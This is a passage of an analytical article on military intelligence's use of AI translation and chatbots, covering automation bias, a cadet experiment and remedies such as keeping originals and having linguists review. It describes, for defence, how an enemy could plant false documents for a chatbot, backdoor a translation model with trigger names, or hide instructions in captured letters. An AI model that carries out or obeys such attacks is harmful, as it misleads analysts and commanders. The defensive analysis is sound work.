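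CNN's sources described an error, not an attack, but an enemy could exploit the same weakness by planting a false document about a cargo where a chatbot would find it. Checking the source would then be less effective. An analyst who looks for the source of an invented claim finds nothing, and if the chatbot has misread a document, he can see the mistake by opening it. But a planted document does contain the claim, so he also has to find out who wrote it and how that person could know.

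### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on software. An analyst with this bias may act on a false translation, or overlook an important intercept because the software gave it a low score. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Algorithm aversion can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

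Their paper also describes one of the few experiments on this question with military participants. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed a survey with an imaginary target-identification task. Each cadet first made an identification alone, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. This design can reveal both too much trust in the algorithm, when a cadet abandons a correct answer because of its wrong advice, and too little, when a cadet keeps a wrong answer despite its correct advice.

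The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn had conducted for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The cadets were better than the public at judging when to rely on the algorithm.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries, so nationality could explain part of the gap. Only 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, in return for a little course credit, and those more interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it doesn't closely resemble a long wartime shift.

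CNN's sources were less positive about young people's judgement. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story, several said that young analysts in particular are used to AI tools and tend to trust them too readily. Some older officials also blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster. The experiment is better evidence than these impressions, but it can't refute them, because cadets answering a survey are not under pressure to finish a report.

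The West Point results are also hard to apply to translation, because the cadets had their own answers to compare with the algorithm's. An analyst who can't read Arabic has no opinion about a message until the software translates it.

The most relevant evidence on translation comes from civilians. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 452 visitors to a public museum who used imperfect machine translations. Some errors made the wording clumsy, and others changed the meaning. People who didn't know both languages often relied on the translations too much, because they had no way to judge them and no alternative. An analyst who doesn't know the source language and has no linguist to consult is in much the same position.

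Readers may also trust a translation because it reads well. In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning. If analysts do the same, they will be poor at noticing a planted mistranslation in fluent English, such as a sentence that gives the wrong day for a landing. The paper calls for larger and better-designed studies to confirm the result.

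More accurate software can make people less careful. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whom Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The invented figures below show what this could mean for an attack.

| | Older translator | Better translator |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 1,000 messages | 20 | 5 |
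| Share of errors that analysts catch | 60% | 10% |
| Ordinary errors that get through | 8 | 4.5 |
| Chance that a planted error gets through | 40% | 90% |

The agency is right to buy the better translator, because fewer ordinary errors get through. But the attacker benefits too, because the analysts have stopped checking. A precise backdoor leaves every translation correct except the ones it targets, so it gives analysts no reason to be suspicious. The remedies therefore have to keep people checking even when the software is nearly always right.

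### Keeping the original beside the translation

The easiest remedy is to keep the original text or recording with its translation through every later stage. A linguist can then check the translation if a question comes up months later. Without the original, nobody can tell whether the translation is accurate.

Even an analyst who doesn't know the language can compare the digits and length of the original and the translation, or look up one decisive word in a dictionary. But a dictionary can't settle which of two meanings the speaker intended, and few people will look up a word whose English translation seems clear.

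The original text is useful to most analysts mainly because they can send it to someone who can read it. An organisation that keeps originals but has nobody to read them gains little except the ability to investigate after a serious failure.

### Labels, sources and corrections

A label on AI-written passages might have prompted officials to question the report on the Chinese ship sooner, since they found the error and the use of AI at about the same time. But if use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's LLM service, keeps spreading, most reports may soon contain some AI-written text. A general warning will then be less informative, and readers will learn to ignore it.

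A more useful label would describe what the software did and what a person checked. For example, a commander would learn much more from "machine translation from Arabic, not checked by a linguist" than from "contains AI-generated content", which could also refer to a harmless use such as correcting the layout. But even a precise label could cause algorithm aversion, leading officers to dismiss every unchecked translation, including the correct ones.

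Each claim also needs its own source. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a chatbot developed by the CIA, to produce annotated summaries of open-source material, according to Fortune (2024). The annotations help only if analysts open the sources behind them. In the same article, the CIA's then chief technology officer compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

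The sources should also be independent of one another. In the ship case, the conclusion about the cargo was one model's inference, but a reader could easily have assumed that two kinds of evidence agreed, because the chatbot had combined open sources with secret intercepts. Before an irreversible action, an agency could require at least one piece of evidence that has not passed through the same model. If a translated intercept puts a landing on Thursday, satellite images of boats gathering on Wednesday would support it without relying on the translation software. Getting such evidence takes time, and sometimes none exists. An enemy who has planned a larger deception may also have put decoy boats in the harbour.

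Organisations must also be able to correct a report after sending it out. The report on the ship had circulated widely before anyone found the error. A correction that reaches only the officers planning the boarding leaves the false claim in other people's files, where an analyst or a search tool may find it later. The issuing office therefore needs a record of who received each report and which later reports relied on it. It also needs analysts to admit mistakes quickly, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment for using a chatbot.

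### Choosing what a linguist reads

If linguists can't read everything, the agency should choose what to send them by the possible consequences of each message. This is safer than sending the translations with the lowest confidence scores, because a poisoned model may give a false translation a high score. Any message that could lead to a strike, an arrest or the boarding of a ship would go to a linguist, however good the English looked.

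This rule does not cover messages that an attack has made look unimportant, so linguists also have to read some of the material the software discards. Suppose the software sorts 10,000 messages a day and passes 500 to analysts, and an attack has hidden 20 important ones among the other 9,500. A linguist who reads 100 discarded messages chosen at random has about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the linguist does this every day and the attack continues at the same rate, the chance reaches about 88 per cent within ten days. Such checks are a good way to discover a lasting fault, but they would probably be too slow to reveal a landing planned for Thursday.

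Even a linguist can miss an error after reading the machine's version, as the person checking the Israeli grenade-launcher mistranslation did at first. To guard against this, a linguist could follow the order of the West Point test, translating the key sentence before seeing the machine's English and then comparing the two. This takes longer than skimming a finished translation, so an agency would have time to do it only for its most serious cases.

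### Practising with errors and without the tool

Xiao and colleagues found that experiencing the effects of an error could make people reconsider how much they relied on machine translation. An agency could give analysts that experience safely by putting false translations into training exercises and showing what would have followed from them. This would probably make more of an impression than a warning in a manual.

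Such exercises would also measure how well people check. If analysts catch only 4 of 20 false translations, their supervisors know that human review offers little protection, even if the rules require it. The false translations should be fluent and believable, with errors such as a wrong day or a missing "not", because analysts would spot obvious nonsense. They must also stay out of real databases. Too many false translations might teach analysts to distrust good ones, so exercises should include correct translations and record how often analysts reject them.

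Analysts also need to practise without the software. An agency that suspects a backdoor may have to switch off its translation software during a crisis, and it should know in advance how many messages its linguists can handle and which ones they would read first. Regular practice keeps the linguists' skills from fading, but it takes them away from current work, so busy units will be tempted to postpone it.

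These remedies are plausible, but apparently no one has published a test of how well any of them works in an intelligence agency. The evidence for them comes mainly from museum visitors, cadets and reports of past mistakes.

### More linguists or more software?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank that criticised military AI translation in June 2026, wants armed forces to invest in human linguists instead. Much of the evidence supports its concern about AI translation. Linguists can use the context of a conversation, recognise local expressions and say when they are unsure, and prompt injection doesn't work on them.

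The strongest objection is the volume of material. The Pentagon's Maven platform processes about 6 million pages of text every day, which would take 30,000 people to read at 200 pages each. The number of linguists needed is probably smaller, since many of the pages may be in English and most are likely unimportant, but hiring alone still cannot replace automatic sorting. Armed forces also can't add linguists quickly when a war starts somewhere unexpected, because a beginner needs more than a year to learn a language such as Arabic well enough for this work.

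The benefit of speed depends on how quickly someone has to act. A warning of an attack in an hour's time is useless if it waits a day for a translator, and troops under fire may not have a minute to spare. But speed gained the Americans nothing in the ship case. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Commanders could probably have spared an hour to check the cargo of a merchant ship at sea.

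Human interpreters also make mistakes. They mishear words, get tired and know some dialects better than others. An interpreter from the region may favour one side in a local quarrel, and the enemy may threaten or recruit him. A fair comparison would test linguists and software on the same recordings under the same conditions, rather than compare a rested expert with a poor translation system.

Human mistranslations also spread less widely than a model's. A poisoned model repeats its false translation in every message that contains the trigger, for every analyst who uses it, whereas a disloyal interpreter can corrupt only the messages he handles. A colleague who translates one of those messages may also expose him. Linguists are therefore valuable as an independent check even if they are, on average, no more accurate than the software.

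The two sides are closer than they may appear. The institute accepts machine translation for low-stakes work, and NATO and the Israeli military, which both use it, have described human checks. Ordinary intercepts are harder to handle because any of them might turn out to matter. Software has to do the first sorting because people cannot, but an agency that uses it as a reason to cut linguists loses the people who could discover its mistakes. It would make more sense for linguists to spend the time the software saves on checking high-stakes messages, sampling discarded ones and translating new names.

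### Rules, and who has to follow them

Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking AI output, so the analyst in the ship case had none to follow. Different parts of the government use different AI systems under different rules. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets.

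A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six general tenets of responsible AI, which emphasise oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. But in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, points out that a memo is not a department instruction. She says the department has signalled that people should implement the tenets.

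The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. KJZZ's list of tasks includes identifying targets and processing surveillance, but not translation.

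Monitoring matters particularly for translation, because a backdoor may stay hidden until a new code name appears, long after the acceptance tests. The office responsible for these principles has few staff to insist on monitoring. Oliverio reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that, as of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, or roughly one person for every hundred projects. The GAO recommends dealing with the shortage but considers the Pentagon unlikely to fill the vacancies.

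Recent policy has favoured speed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy that promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. The administration has also revoked National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, criticised both decisions in a letter reported in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They asked for inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and the strike on the school in Minab. They also want to know whether other serious failures remain undisclosed. The letter relies on press reports, so it does not confirm CNN's account, but investigators with access to the original records could confirm it.

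International commitments address over-trust directly but are weak. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding. A UN group of experts included measures against automation bias in a provisional text in May 2025, but that text concerns autonomous weapons, so it would not cover an ordinary translation system even if states adopted it. NATO's plan to have translators verify machine output applied to its own language service, not to the intercepts that member states translate.

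Other official work concentrates on security. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and US agencies and their foreign partners issued guidance on protecting AI data. The taxonomy gives buyers and developers a common vocabulary and the guidance recommends precautions, but neither involves testing a particular system or requires a supplier to change it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a red-teaming programme called SABER, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Red-teaming provides evidence only about the systems and attacks it covers, so showing that a drone's vision software resists an altered image is no evidence that translation software will resist a false sentence pair.

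A red team for translation would need linguists as well as engineers. It could plant false translations of an invented brigade's name in a copy of the training data, or hide instructions in captured letters. It could then give the output to working analysts who did not know which messages had been altered, and count how many errors reached a finished report, which a test of the software alone cannot measure.

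An armed force can make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, without waiting for new laws. For a translation system, the contract could require the supplier to provide error rates for each language and dialect, provide records of where the training data came from, and allow hostile tests. It could also require the supplier to announce any change to the underlying model, so that the buyer can repeat the tests before analysts rely on the new version.
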